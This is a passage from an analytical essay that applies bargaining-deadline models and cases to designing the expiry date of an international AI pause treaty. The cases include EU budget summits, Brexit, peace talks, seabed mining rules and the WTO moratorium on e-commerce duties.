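No further price cuts are possible at the deadline, T, so buyers who refused a price a moment earlier because they expected a lower one now accept it. Many agreements therefore arrive at the deadline without a last-minute concession, since the final price is no lower than the one just before it. Similarly, the Bilkent students with ninety seconds conceded about as much as those with ten minutes.

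### How large is the final block?

The size of the block depends on the spread of possible values and on what each side gets without a deal. Suppose the values still possible at T run from zero to k, and the chance that v is below any level x in that range is (x/k)^a. If a = 1, all values are equally likely, and a larger a makes high values more likely.

A buyer accepts a price p at T if v − p is at least βv, or in other words if v is at least p/(1 − β). Let the seller choose a price that everyone with a value above xk will accept. The seller's expected income is then k multiplied by

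(1 − β) × x × (1 − x^a) + α × a/(a + 1) × x^(a+1).

The first term is income from a sale, and the second is what the seller gets when there is no deal. A higher price brings in more from each sale but makes a sale less likely. The best choice of x gives the chance of agreement once the deadline is reached:

μ = 1 − 1/(1 + a(1 − α − β)/(1 − β)).

Suppose a = 1 and the remaining buyers' values run up to 100. If both sides get nothing without a deal, the seller's best final price is 50, and half the buyers accept. If each side would get a quarter of the buyer's value without a deal, the best price is 45. Only buyers with a value above 60 accept, so the chance of agreement is 0.40. If each side would get 45 percent, the chance falls to about 0.15.

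When α + β = 1, the chance of agreement at the deadline is zero, so the rush at the deadline disappears. A buyer will pay at most (1 − β)v, which equals αv, the amount the seller would get from that buyer without a deal. Nothing is lost by failing to agree, so no price can make one side better off without making the other worse off.

The table also includes the earlier deals. Its figures are calculated with a = 1 and with a deal at T worth about 10 percent less than the same deal at the start.

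| Share each side gets without a deal | Chance of agreement once T is reached | All pairs: deal before T | All pairs: deal at T | All pairs: no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 19% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| 25% | 0.40 | 21% | 32% | 47% |
| 45% | 0.15 | 20% | 12% | 68% |
| 50% | 0 | 19% | 0% | 81% |

Worse disagreement payoffs lead to more agreement overall, and Fuchs and Skrzypacz found that a larger share of it then comes just before the deadline. The share of early deals hardly changes, because those are driven by impatience rather than fear of the deadline. This gives some support to the expectation that a fixed expiry date will push governments to reach a deal, but only if they would lose a lot themselves from a lapse. Harm to other people does not affect α or β unless the negotiators care about it.

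Even when failure leaves both sides with nothing, half of the pairs that reach the deadline fail to agree. The seller asks for 50, knowing that the buyer may value the good at only 30, because a lower price would give away too much to buyers who would have paid more. Two parties may therefore fail to replace an expiring agreement even when its lapse would be painful, both want a successor, and neither makes a mistake.

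The two shares affect μ differently. If the seller gets nothing without a deal, μ is 0.50 for any buyer's share β below 1. A buyer with a good alternative gets a lower price but is no less likely to agree. If instead the seller would keep half the value and the buyer nothing, μ falls to 0.33. In this model, agreement is less likely when the side making the demands can do well without a deal. Which AI powers might be in that position depends on their prospects in a renewed race.

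The union contracts that Cramton and Tracy studied fit this pattern reasonably well. Most negotiations ran past the expiry date, which usually did little damage, but the risk of a strike or lockout could explain why settlements clustered around that date.

### More time

With a later deadline, a buyer and seller who wait until it lose more, because delay makes a deal worth less. But a later deadline also weakens the bargaining position of a seller who cannot profitably wait that long, which lowers prices from the start and speeds up early sales. When the deadline is very distant, threatening to wait for it gives the seller almost no leverage, and nearly everyone trades soon after talks start.

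Which effect is larger depends on how much the parties lose if they fail to agree. With a = 1 and nothing for either side without a deal, an immediate deadline preserves 75 percent of the possible gains. That share keeps rising as the deadline moves later, to 77 percent if waiting until T would reduce a deal's value by about a tenth and 83 percent if it would reduce it by about a third. If each side instead gets half the value without a deal, an immediate deadline wastes nothing, since the parties take their halves. The total then falls to 92 percent and 86 percent as the deadline moves later, and recovers to 97 percent only when T is so distant that waiting for it would eliminate most of the deal's value.

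Fuchs and Skrzypacz also found that, for deadlines of intermediate length, worse prospects after the deadline can leave the parties better off overall. A seller who fears failure will ask for less on the last day, and so cannot credibly ask for as much before it. The gain may be small. If a deal would lose 63 percent of its value by waiting until the deadline, cutting each side's disagreement share from a half to a quarter raises the parties' combined payoff from 91 to 92 percent. Negotiators could try to create this gain, for instance by writing penalties for a lapse into the agreement.

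We can't use this model to calculate the ideal length of an AI pause in months, because it applies the same discount rate to both sides. A government that believes a pause is preventing a catastrophe may see another year of talks as a benefit, while a company whose data centres stand idle may see it as a heavy loss.

### A date that nobody knows

Deals cluster at the deadline T because everyone knows which offer is the last. Suppose instead that the talks could end at any moment, with the same chance each day and no time for a final offer. The seller could never truthfully tell the buyer that this was the last opportunity, and agreements would arrive at a steady rate.

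There would also be more deals. If the parties lose almost nothing from ordinary delay and a = 1, the chance of a deal before the talks end is (1 − α − β)/(1 − β). If each side would get a quarter of the value when the talks fail, this chance is 0.67, compared with 0.40 for a fixed date. If each would get 45 percent, it is 0.18 instead of 0.15. If failure gives both sides nothing, they agree almost at once, because the seller has no reason to wait for the end and cannot commit to a high price, so the price collapses. If failure destroys none of the value, the chance of a deal is zero under either kind of date.

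The comparison is rather extreme, because it lets the seller revise the price continuously and gives the buyer no reason to fear that the seller will walk out. But it shows that a fixed date lets the side making the offers credibly say "take it or leave it." This helps the seller, but worthwhile deals are lost when buyers refuse the final offer, as some do.

The model leaves out much of what happens in treaty talks. In it, one side makes all the offers, and only the other has private information. Governments negotiating over AI would both make proposals, and each would have secrets, such as how advanced its research was and how much it really feared a race. A proposal would then reveal something about the side making it, so either might hold back from making one. The model also keeps the disagreement shares fixed over time, though they would probably change during a pause, and it doesn't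 let anyone extend T. Its numbers are best used to judge the direction of each change's effect, not to estimate how often real governments would agree.

### Holding out to look strong

In the seller's case, the side with the secret waits for a better price. Waiting can also change what the other side believes. Suppose a plaintiff knows how badly an accident hurt them and the defendant does not. A plaintiff with minor injuries has more reason to take a modest offer, so each refusal suggests a stronger claim. The refusal is credible because a plaintiff with a weak case would be taking a risk by refusing too.

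*The Dynamics of Pretrial Negotiation* (Spier, 1992) analyses bargaining in which one side has better information and the dispute goes to court if the two sides cannot settle. In the model, much of the settlement comes just before trial, and many cases go to court anyway. If every round of talks has a fixed cost, settlements follow a U-shape, with some at the start, when an agreement saves the cost of all the later rounds, fewer in the middle, and many at the end. These patterns remain when the time between offers shrinks towards zero, so slow correspondence between lawyers does not explain them. A lull in the middle of talks is therefore weak evidence about whether they will succeed.

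Spier also considered what happens when the parties' own choices determine the trial date. Some disputes then end in court even when both sides know everything about the case. Each side can go to trial because it expects the other to, although both would have saved money by settling. Talks over AI could fail in the same way, even if inspectors could tell every government exactly what its rivals had built.

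Negotiators may also wait because they want to seem stubborn. In *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, Fanning (2016) assumes that a few negotiators will never accept less than they have demanded. Ordinary negotiators then gain by imitating them, since the other side may give in to someone who seems immovable. Two imitators can hold out against each other for a long time, each hoping that the other will concede first, even though both know they risk reaching the deadline without a deal.

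In Fanning's model, the deadline's arrival is uncertain. According to Simsek and Yildiz's summary, the rate at which people settle rises linearly with the risk that the deadline is about to arrive. When the risk of losing everything in the next hour goes up, each side will keep holding out only if the other has become more likely to give in during that hour.

An uncertain deadline does not always spread agreements evenly over time. If the parties know that the talks will probably end in a particular week, many will settle in that week. Agreements come at a steady rate only if the risk of the talks ending is also steady.

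Leaders in international talks can easily pretend to be obstinate by announcing in public that they will never accept a certain term, though some who say this mean it. A government that called inspections of its data centres unacceptable in the first month might be preparing to accept them in the last, and its rivals could not be sure until then.

### Offers that arrive too late

Negotiators can also delay because they lose little by waiting and gain an advantage by making the last offer. Ma and Manove (1993) modeled this in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*. Players can hold back an offer for as long as they like, but each offer takes a random amount of time to reach the other side. An offer sent late leaves the other player little time to make a counteroffer, but one sent too late may miss the deadline.

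The players begin by doing nothing. Later they make and reject offers, and any agreement comes near the end. Sometimes they miss the deadline, although both would have preferred almost any deal to none and neither is hiding anything about its position. When they do agree, they can expect to split the gains almost evenly. Both sides can stall in this game, whereas in the Boston game only one side could make offers, and stalling won it a larger share.

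*Bargaining with Deadlines and Random Delays* (Ma and Manove 1990), an earlier version of the paper, points out that the deadline may be set from outside or by one of the parties, if that party has credibly committed to it. The risk that an offer made late will miss the deadline is the same in either case.

Treaty negotiators have to wait for ministers, lawyers and allied governments to approve a text. The time this takes is hard to predict and grows with the complexity of the proposal. A delegation that saved its real offer for the final days of an AI pause could therefore run out of time to conclude an agreement that every government involved would have signed.

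eBay auctions ended at a fixed time, while Amazon's auction site extended an auction whenever somebody bid in the final minutes. Roth and Ockenfels (2002) used a similar idea, that a last-moment bid may fail to go through, to explain why people bid late on eBay but not on Amazon. Amazon's extensions also meant that a bidder could not win by leaving rivals too little time to respond. By the same logic, automatically extending the pause for a short time whenever a government tabled a new proposal would remove one reason for holding proposals back, though it would not sway a government that preferred the pause to lapse.

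### When each side expects to be stronger later

In the explanations so far, parties who judge the situation correctly can still have good reasons to wait. Simsek and Yildiz study parties who are too optimistic. In their example, Ann and Bob must divide a dollar before a deadline or lose it. Each expects to be in a stronger position on the final day and to get 75 cents. They cannot both be right, since their expectations add up to $1.50.

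Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a dollar, and waiting until the deadline reduces its value to 80 cents in today's money. Each expects to get three quarters of that, or 60 cents, by waiting. No division of a dollar today can give them 60 cents each, so they wait. They would settle at once only if waiting reduced the dollar's value to less than about 67 cents. On the final day they can both see who is stronger, and they divide the money accordingly. At least one of them gets less than they expected, but accepts because refusing would then mean getting nothing.

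Optimistic negotiators wait for the last day in particular because being the stronger side wins the most then. Turning down a deal on an earlier day only delays agreement a little, so the stronger side can claim only a little more. On the last day, both sides lose the whole dollar if they don't agree, so the stronger one can claim a much larger share. Each side expects to be the stronger one, so both wait. Simsek and Yildiz calculate that this delay can waste as much as half of what there is to divide if both parties are extremely optimistic. For Ann and Bob, the limit is a third.

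In *Durable Bargaining Power and Stochastic Deadlines*, Simsek and Yildiz (2009) call it ironic that people impose firm deadlines to stop negotiators from dragging things out, since they can give optimists a reason to delay. They cite research by Babcock and Loewenstein as evidence that optimism is common in real negotiations. They suggest making the date less certain, or placing it in a period when the balance of power is still shifting. If the deadline could fall well after the first possible date, events could still change who is stronger, so strength on any one day is worth less.

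Their later formulas indicate the size of this effect. With a fully firm date, delay can cost Ann and Bob up to a third of the dollar. Suppose instead that the deadline becomes possible on a certain day, and that from then on its chance of arriving in any given week is only one and a half times the chance of an event that resets the balance of power. If ordinary impatience is small enough to ignore, delay can then cost them at most a fifth of the dollar.

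A random end also reduced waiting in the seller's case, but for a different reason. An uncertain date weakens the seller's final offer in that model, while in this one it makes a strong final position less appealing. Neither model shows that governments would accept an uncertain end date for an AI pause, and a company that had to plan its data centres around one would probably object.

In Vasserman and Yildiz's model of pretrial bargaining, moderate optimism about the judge's decision delays a settlement, and stronger optimism can prevent one. Depending on how optimistic the two sides are, they may settle immediately, at some date before the trial, at the deadline itself, or never. They also settle as soon as public information about the case arrives, because it removes the disagreement that was preventing a deal.

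Optimism can delay an agreement or prevent one, and the difference matters for an AI pause. Ann and Bob are each optimistic about their share of a deal, but both know they get nothing without one. Two governments could instead be optimistic about what happens if the pause lapses. If each expected to win a renewed race, the payoffs they expected from disagreement could add up to more than they thought a successor agreement was worth, and the expiry date would put no pressure on either. Public evidence about the state of the race, or about the dangers of the systems it would produce, might then do more to bring about a deal than the date would.

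### Waiting for an election

Elections can have the same effect as deadlines, because they settle who will be in a strong position for the next few years. Simsek and Yildiz cite the political scientist David Mayhew's count of important American laws between 1947 and 1990. Congress passed 25 percent fewer of them in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. In late 1999, after President Clinton had vetoed their tax cuts, Republicans in the House of Representatives were reluctant to negotiate a compromise because they hoped their party would win back the presidency. It did, and Republicans passed a sweeping tax cut in 2001.

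Simsek and Yildiz also expected more delay before elections when the president cannot run again, since those contests tend to be more open. Congress seemed to pass fewer important laws before such elections, but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

It would therefore matter how close an AI pause's expiry date was to an election. The United States needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify a treaty, which normally requires support from both parties. If a pause expired a few months after a presidential election, senators who expected their side to win might prefer to leave the successor agreement to the next administration. Foreign governments might also wait to see whom they would be dealing with. The new president would then take office with only weeks left to negotiate.

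## Do deadlines make EU summits and treaty talks succeed?

Governments can often extend their own deadlines, unlike students in a bargaining experiment. European Union leaders are famous for settling at dawn after a night of talks, but some of their supposed deadlines have been much firmer than others.

### The July 2020 budget summit

The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and every member government has to agree to the plan. On 17 July 2020 the leaders met in Brussels to settle the budget for 2021 to 2027, along with a fund to help countries recover from the pandemic. They had planned to meet for two days but reached a deal early on the fifth. They agreed on a budget of about €1.07 trillion and a recovery fund of €750 billion. A group of northern governments had insisted on cutting the fund's grants from €500 billion to €390 billion.

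If the leaders had gone home without a deal, they would probably have held another summit. They had already failed once, in February, and the old budget ran until the end of December. The recession made a deal in July urgent. Italy and Spain wanted the recovery money quickly, and another failure might have alarmed the investors who lent to them.

The firmer date was 31 December, and the leaders nearly missed it. In November Hungary and Poland blocked the package over a rule tying EU money to respect for the rule of law. Without a new budget, the EU would still have had money, because its treaty carries over the previous year's spending limits, but many spending programmes would have lost their legal basis and the recovery fund could not have started. Other governments also signalled that they might create the fund without Hungary and Poland, which both stood to receive large sums from it.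 The two governments gave way on 10 December in return for a declaration on how the EU would apply the rule. The threat worked because the governments blocking the deal would have borne the losses if it failed.

### Two Brexit deadlines

Under Article 50 of the EU treaty, a country that gives notice leaves two years later, with or without an agreement. Britain gave notice on 29 March 2017. Leaving without an agreement would have brought immediate tariffs and customs checks, doubt about the rights of millions of migrants, and possibly a hard border in Ireland. The British government and the EU both wanted to avoid that, and they agreed on a text in November 2018.

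The exit date still slipped three times, from 29 March 2019 to 12 April, then to 31 October, and then to 31 January 2020. Article 50 allows an extension if the departing country and all the other members agree, and each time they did. The obstacle was the House of Commons, which rejected the agreement three times. Some of the MPs who voted against it hoped to stop Brexit, and others wanted a more complete break from the EU. Both groups could expect more time if the vote failed.

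The October deadline may have helped the talks even though it slipped. Boris Johnson, who had become prime minister that summer promising to leave on time, agreed a revised text with the EU on 17 October. But Parliament had passed a law requiring him to ask for an extension if MPs had not approved a deal, and the EU granted one three days before the deadline.

Britain then had until 31 December 2020 to negotiate a trade deal, while EU rules continued to apply. The two sides could have extended this period by one or two years, but only if they agreed to before 1 July. The British government refused, having already passed a law against asking for an extension. After that, missing the December deadline would have meant tariffs on trade in both directions and ended EU boats' automatic access to British fishing waters. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility estimated in November that failure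 to reach a deal would cut the country's output by a further 2 percent in the first year.

The negotiators missed several self-imposed deadlines that autumn. Johnson had set a deadline of 15 October, and the European Parliament had said it needed a text by 20 December to vote before the new year. They reached a deal on 24 December. The British Parliament approved it in one day, and the EU applied it provisionally from 1 January, four months before the European Parliament finished voting on it. The two sides met the legal deadline partly by postponing that vote, which would normally have come first.

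The Brexit talks of 2019 and late 2020 are about as close to a controlled comparison as diplomacy is likely to offer. The parties were the same, and the consequences of failure were broadly similar. They repeatedly postponed the deadline in 2019, but in late 2020 they had no easy way to do so and reached a deal with a week to spare. The comparison is far from perfect, because Johnson had won a large majority in the meantime and no longer had to worry much about losing a vote in the Commons.

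### The budget for 2028 to 2034

EU leaders are negotiating their next seven-year budget. The sums under discussion range from €1.5 trillion (The Irish Times, *EU leaders ‘light years away’ from landing deal*, 2026) to nearly €2 trillion (Council of the EU, *The EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034*, 2026). The leaders have been aiming for a deal by the end of 2026, before France elects a new president the following spring.

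It looks doubtful that deadlines make EU summits and treaty talks succeed. A summit in October put the timetable for the EU's next long-term budget in question, according to Euronews' *Inconclusive sparring at EU summit puts budget timeline into question* (2026). António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, published *A realistic proposal for the EU's next long-term budget* (2026) the day before they met again on 26 November. Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reports that the November summit was chaotic and settled nothing. The leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December, according to Europa Press' *Los líderes de la UE retomarán en diciembre la negociación del presupuesto* (2026).

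The leaders' public defiance may not predict the outcome well. The Irish Times' *Brussels political theatre sets stage for marathon EU budget showdown* (2026) describes leaders defending national interests in public while privately preparing for long negotiations. This fits Fanning's model, in which each side gains by seeming immovable. But the leaders lose little by missing the December target. The current budget runs until the end of 2027, and if they have not agreed by then, the treaty will again carry over the old spending limits. The French election gives them a reason to hurry, though a government may prefer to wait if it expects the next French president to be more sympathetic.

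Even if EU decisions clustered each June and December, it would be hard to tell whether deadlines were the cause. Member governments take six-month turns running the Council, where national ministers negotiate laws. Häge (2017) explains that the government in the chair decides who meets, when and for how long. It can schedule the easiest deals for its last weeks and leave the hopeless ones to its successor. Records of EU law-making from 1999 to 2024 show that laws move faster when national leaders have made them a priority, but mainly in the early stages of negotiation. This is some evidence that leaders can speed up talks by giving an issue attention, with a final date playing little part.

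### Sixty-eight peace negotiations

Summits that produce an agreement get most of the attention, but few people check how long the agreement lasted. *Time to Agree* (Pinfari, 2010) examines both how long agreements held and how much they covered, using 68 rounds of negotiation in territorial conflicts between 1990 and 2005. It separates deadlines that came from events, such as an election or an expiring ceasefire, from those that mediators created, for example by calling a summit and threatening to end it.

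Pinfari used fuzzy-set analysis, which gives each round of talks a score between 0 and 1 on every condition, such as time pressure, the intensity of the fighting or the number of disputed issues. Software then identifies combinations of conditions that regularly occur with a given outcome. A combination's consistency is 1 if every case fits the pattern, and Pinfari treats about 0.8 as acceptable.

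Broad agreements were associated with time pressure when both sides were stuck in a war that was hurting them (consistency 0.79), and with no time pressure when outsiders were heavily involved (0.77). In the main analysis, lasting agreements were associated only with the combination of little time pressure and less intense fighting (0.80). Pinfari concludes that deadlines may help negotiators reach a broad agreement but tend to make it less lasting.

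The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. Two other combinations were more consistently associated with lasting agreements, and neither included time pressure. Mediators also tend to impose deadlines when talks are deadlocked, so some agreements may have collapsed because the conflicts were already harder to resolve.

Pinfari also argues that complicated negotiations, especially, produce more durable agreements when nobody is in a hurry. This claim rests on the 43 rounds in which both sides were trapped in a stalemate that hurt them both. Among the rounds with many disputed issues, complicated decision-making and no pressing outside event, 7 had little pressure from mediators and scored between 0.98 and 1 for consistency with a lasting agreement. Another 12 had strong pressure from mediators and scored between 0.97 and 0.98. This gap is so small that it is weak evidence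 that mediators' deadlines harm complicated talks. Pinfari acknowledges that time pressure mattered less than the complexity of the conflict.

The measure of pressure is also rather loose. It counts holding talks in a third country as artificial pressure, and 39 of the 68 rounds were held in one. Mediators openly used deadlines in only 15 rounds. Only 6 rounds took place under an expiring ceasefire, which is the closest thing in the study to an expiring AI pause.

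The four case studies give a better idea of how extra time can help. On Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea, a secessionist war had continued through several peace efforts before New Zealand hosted talks in 1997 and told the parties there was no time limit. The island's rival factions first reached an understanding among themselves, which they had failed to do at an earlier meeting sponsored by Australia. They then signed a truce at Burnham, which held and led to a full settlement in 2001. In Casamance, a region of Senegal, most rebel groups likewise met before the 2004 peace agreement, including armed wings that had stayed away from a similar meeting the previous October. Pinfari found no sign that anyone had deliberately slowed the Senegalese talks, and in both places military and political changes probably mattered more than the time allowed for talks.

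The other two cases are American summits with heavy pressure at the end. At Dayton in 1995, the negotiators ended the war in Bosnia. By the time the Americans pressed hardest, the parties had settled nearly everything except the exact boundary between Bosnia's two halves. At Camp David in 2000, Israeli and Palestinian leaders arrived without a clear agenda, still disagreed about most of the main issues in the final days, and left without a deal. The two conflicts differed in many other ways, but a deadline plausibly works better when one dispute remains than when many do.

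Both uses of time matter for an AI treaty. A government would have to reconcile its own security agencies, companies and legislators before it could sign anything, much as the Bougainville factions had to agree with each other first. Time pressure may also affect diplomats differently from people who bargain for themselves, because diplomats always negotiate on behalf of others. Mosterd and Rutte (2000), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*, had people play a version of the game of chicken, in which each side does best if the other gives way and both do badly if neither does. Time pressure made people bargaining for themselves less competitive and more likely to agree, but people bargaining for constituents became more competitive and reached an impasse more often.

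### The two-year rule for seabed mining

Deep-sea mining is the case with the most direct lesson for a pause. The International Seabed Authority, which operates under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, controls mining in waters beyond any country's jurisdiction. Companies can explore there for nodules rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, but the Authority has never adopted rules for commercial mining.

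A 1994 agreement has a provision meant to end that sort of delay. A member state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can demand that the Authority's Council finish the rules within two years. If the Council fails and the company has applied, the Council "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the application. Nauru, a Pacific island state with some 12,000 people, invoked this provision in the summer of 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The Council then had until 9 July 2023.

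In theory this was a strong threat, because governments that wanted strict rules would have to agree on them in time or see mining begin with hardly any. But the deadline passed without a code. The Council did not have a single text containing all the draft rules until March 2024, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026). It finished a first reading that July and a second a year later. In July 2026 it was still working on a third version, and delegates made progress on issues including test mining and preventing monopolies but did not adopt a code. No autumn session appears to have followed.

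The threat failed partly because governments disagreed about what it meant. Some thought the words "provisionally approve" required the Council to approve an application. Others argued that the Council could consider an application and reject it, since the Convention also requires it to protect the marine environment. In March 2023 the Council stated that commercial mining should not go ahead without rules, and after the deadline it set itself a new, non-binding target of 2025. Nauru's company had also not yet applied by 9 July, so the Council had nothing to approve. Governments that opposed mining could reasonably expect the deadline to pass quietly, as it did.

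Missing the date was also the better outcome for some governments. The Council needs a consensus to adopt the rules, so any of its 36 members can hold them up. Without rules, mining under the Authority's control is unlikely to start. Earth Negotiations Bulletin counts 46 countries that now support a moratorium or precautionary pause. Some of them may want good rules eventually, but none has to make a concession to prevent mining next year. Delay mostly hurts the companies. Many of them have spent much less on exploration than they had planned, and they blame the missing rules.

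The Metals Company turned to the United States instead. The country has never joined the Convention, and a 1980 American law lets the government license seabed mining in international waters. In March 2025, as the Council was finishing a two-week meeting, the company's American subsidiary announced that it would apply under that law. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, replied that any unilateral mining would violate international law. The US government certified the company's exploration application anyway, and conservation groups sued over that decision in September 2026. The groups complained in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that officials had withheld the relevant documents from the public. The company expects a decision on its exploration licence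 and its commercial mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

The American route would not free the company or the US government from every obligation. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that customary international law still requires a country outside the Convention to prevent pollution and assess environmental damage in advance. Two exploration contractors, including Nauru's, are also challenging in court how the Authority handled suspected breaches of their obligations. The case is the first of its kind before the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

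Even so, with an American licence, the company that had relied on Nauru to press for rules can now hope to mine even if the Authority never agrees on a code. After more than a year, the prospect of mining outside the system had not brought the other governments to a consensus on the code, though one might have expected it to frighten them into finishing. In July they unanimously reaffirmed that the Authority alone should regulate such mining, and discussed asking the tribunal for its opinion.

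An AI pause would face the same danger if a country with enough chips stayed outside it. A company that could move its training runs there would have less reason to care what the members negotiated.

### Who can move the date

When all sides fear failing to agree by a deadline and can move it together, they usually do, so a high cost of failure does not make a deadline firm. A British exit from the EU without an agreement would have been worse for both Britain and the EU than a failed budget summit, and that is largely why they kept postponing the exit. The negotiators who reached the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme also postponed their deadline several times.

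If the members of an AI treaty could extend the pause only by unanimous consent, its end date would be most likely to hold when one member welcomed a lapse and refused the extension. That government's refusal would make the date firm, but it would also be the government with the least reason to compromise.

The EU-UK trade talks of December 2020 had a firm deadline without this problem, because both sides wanted a deal and the easy route to an extension had closed six months earlier. Both conditions may be hard to create on purpose. Governments that rule out extending a pause risk that a member secretly prefers to let the pause lapse, or will come to prefer that before it ends.

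They would also have to make clear what a lapse would do, which the seabed rule did not. A treaty's limits on training might end on a certain day while the national laws that enforce them have no end date. Companies in one country could then resume training at once, while those in another waited for their legislature to act. The governments would therefore bargain with different ideas of what they stood to lose from a lapse.

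## What happened when civilian moratoria reached their end dates?

Governments sometimes ban an activity for a few years to give themselves time to write permanent rules. The World Trade Organization did this with customs duties on downloads, Switzerland with genetically modified crops, and the United States with taxes on internet access. Each ban was initially set to last five years or less, but governments were still extending all three more than 15 years later.

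### Customs duties on downloads

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members and makes its main decisions by consensus, so any member can block one. In May 1998 the members promised not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions", such as software sent over the internet. They also started a work programme on how trade rules should apply to electronic commerce. The promise would lapse unless ministers renewed it at their conferences, held about every two years.

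The WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions lapsed on 30 March 2026. *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Junio, 2026) describes this as the first lapse, but *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) identifies two earlier ones. The ministerial conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 collapsed over other subjects before ministers had renewed the moratorium, and members restored it in 2001 and 2004. These gaps did little harm, because no member has ever charged such duties. The difficulty of taxing downloads probably deterred governments more than the moratorium did, since nobody could enforce the moratorium through the WTO's dispute system.

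Renewal became harder as more trade moved online. By 2022 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka were threatening to block it, partly because they feared losing tariff revenue. Ministers reached agreement in the last days of that year's conference and, for the first time, wrote in an expiry date. The ban would end on 31 March 2024 unless members extended it. In 2024 they moved the date to the next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and did not mention a further extension.

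The work programme had meanwhile failed to settle even what the ban covered. The United States thought it covered the content of a transmission, such as the film in a downloaded file, but India disagreed. Indonesia took India's view and created a tariff category for some digital goods. Joseph Barloon, the American ambassador to the WTO, later told other members that the programme had never achieved its purpose (Barloon (2026), in *WTO General Council Meeting*).

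### Two years or nearly five

When ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, they disagreed about how long to extend the ban, though hardly anyone still wanted it to end at once. The United States and its co-sponsors wanted to make it permanent, while Brazil wanted to extend it only until the next conference, as ministers had usually done.

The two sides moved closer during the talks. The Americans eventually accepted an end date of 31 December 2030, and USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) reports that 164 members supported this and only Brazil and Turkey opposed it. *WTO talks end in deadlock after Brazil blocks deal over e-commerce duties* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Brazil then proposed four years with a review halfway through. If so, the offers were about nine months and a review clause apart. *MC14* (Kanth, 2026), citing unnamed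 participants, reports instead that Brazil never accepted more than two years. Both accounts could be true if Brazil meant the review as a chance to end the ban at the halfway point.

The length of the extension mattered because a government that can block a renewal can ask for something in return each time one comes up. Brazil, a major farm exporter, wanted progress in the WTO's stalled talks on agriculture, and diplomats quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Brazil’s objection pushes crunch WTO talks down to the wire* (2026) described its objection as a protest at the lack of progress. With a two-year extension, Brazil could have made the same demand in 2028, but under the American text it would have had to wait until 2030. A Brazilian diplomat also told Le Poidevin that nobody could predict what electronic commerce would look like in four or five years, while the United States argued that businesses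 needed to plan further ahead.

India bargained in a similar way. It arrived opposed to renewal, then offered not to block a two-year extension if members kept a separate agreement on investment out of the WTO's rules, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. The end date let every member demand something in return for not blocking renewal, including members that cared more about farming or investment than about duties on downloads.

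The United States also had something to trade. A second WTO moratorium barred governments from bringing intellectual property complaints against policies that broke no rule but deprived them of a benefit they had expected. India and many other developing countries valued this protection, while the United States thought it harmful. Members had usually renewed the two moratoria together, so each camp stood to lose something if the talks failed. In Yaoundé the United States agreed to extend the second for as long as the first. Kanth's sources thought this could win India's support for a four-year extension, and India did drop its opposition. But the pairing did not persuade Brazil, and both moratoria lapsed.

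The conference chair, Cameroon's trade minister, said that the ministers had run out of time. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) comments that this usually happens when meetings are deadlocked. A lack of time may still have contributed. In a later paper on how to run these conferences, Cameroon pointed out that most ministers leave after about two days, before the decisions begin. Many of the people with the authority to make concessions had therefore gone home by the time the deadline should have put pressure on them to do so.

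### After the lapse

The chair asked members to keep the proposals open until the WTO's General Council met in early May, which in effect set a second deadline. Barloon told the Council that the American offer would expire at the end of that meeting. Turkey withdrew its objection. Brazil still refused anything longer than a renewable two-year extension, though it was willing to reconsider if other members showed they were serious about agriculture (Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026)). The second deadline may have helped to move Turkey, but the WTO decides by consensus, so Brazil's objection was enough to block agreement.

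By July the members still had no agreement, and the Council's chair planned to restart consultations after the summer (EEAS's *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026)). The Council met again in October and took no decision on the lapsed ban, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. On 30 November the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told members that substantive talks had not resumed in any of its negotiating areas (WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026)). The next ministerial conference is in 2028.

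The expiry date put little pressure on either of the main opponents, because each would do about as well without a deal as under the ban on duties. The United States already had promises from dozens of countries, including nearly all its major trading partners, not to tax American digital transmissions. In May it also launched a pact with 18 other members, including Japan and South Korea, not to charge one another these duties (Gulf Daily News). Brazil kept its freedom to introduce duties and could still trade its consent for something on agriculture.

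On 28 March, two days before the ban ended, a larger group of 66 members with about 70 percent of world trade announced that they would bring a separate Agreement on Electronic Commerce into force among themselves (DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026)). It covers areas such as electronic payments and consumer protection, and permanently bans customs duties on transmissions between its parties. It takes effect once 45 of them ratify it, and they are aiming for mid-2027, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*.

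This is the closest the WTO came to a successor agreement, and the end date was at most part of the reason. The group started exploring the idea in 2017, years before anyone wrote an expiry date into the moratorium, and settled the text in July 2024. It then tried to add the agreement to the WTO's rules but could not get the required consensus. Jose reports that the clause on duties became more important to the participants as they grew worried that the moratorium would lapse. That worry may also explain why they stopped waiting for a consensus in March 2026, although ministers like to have something to announce at a conference even when no moratorium is about to expire.

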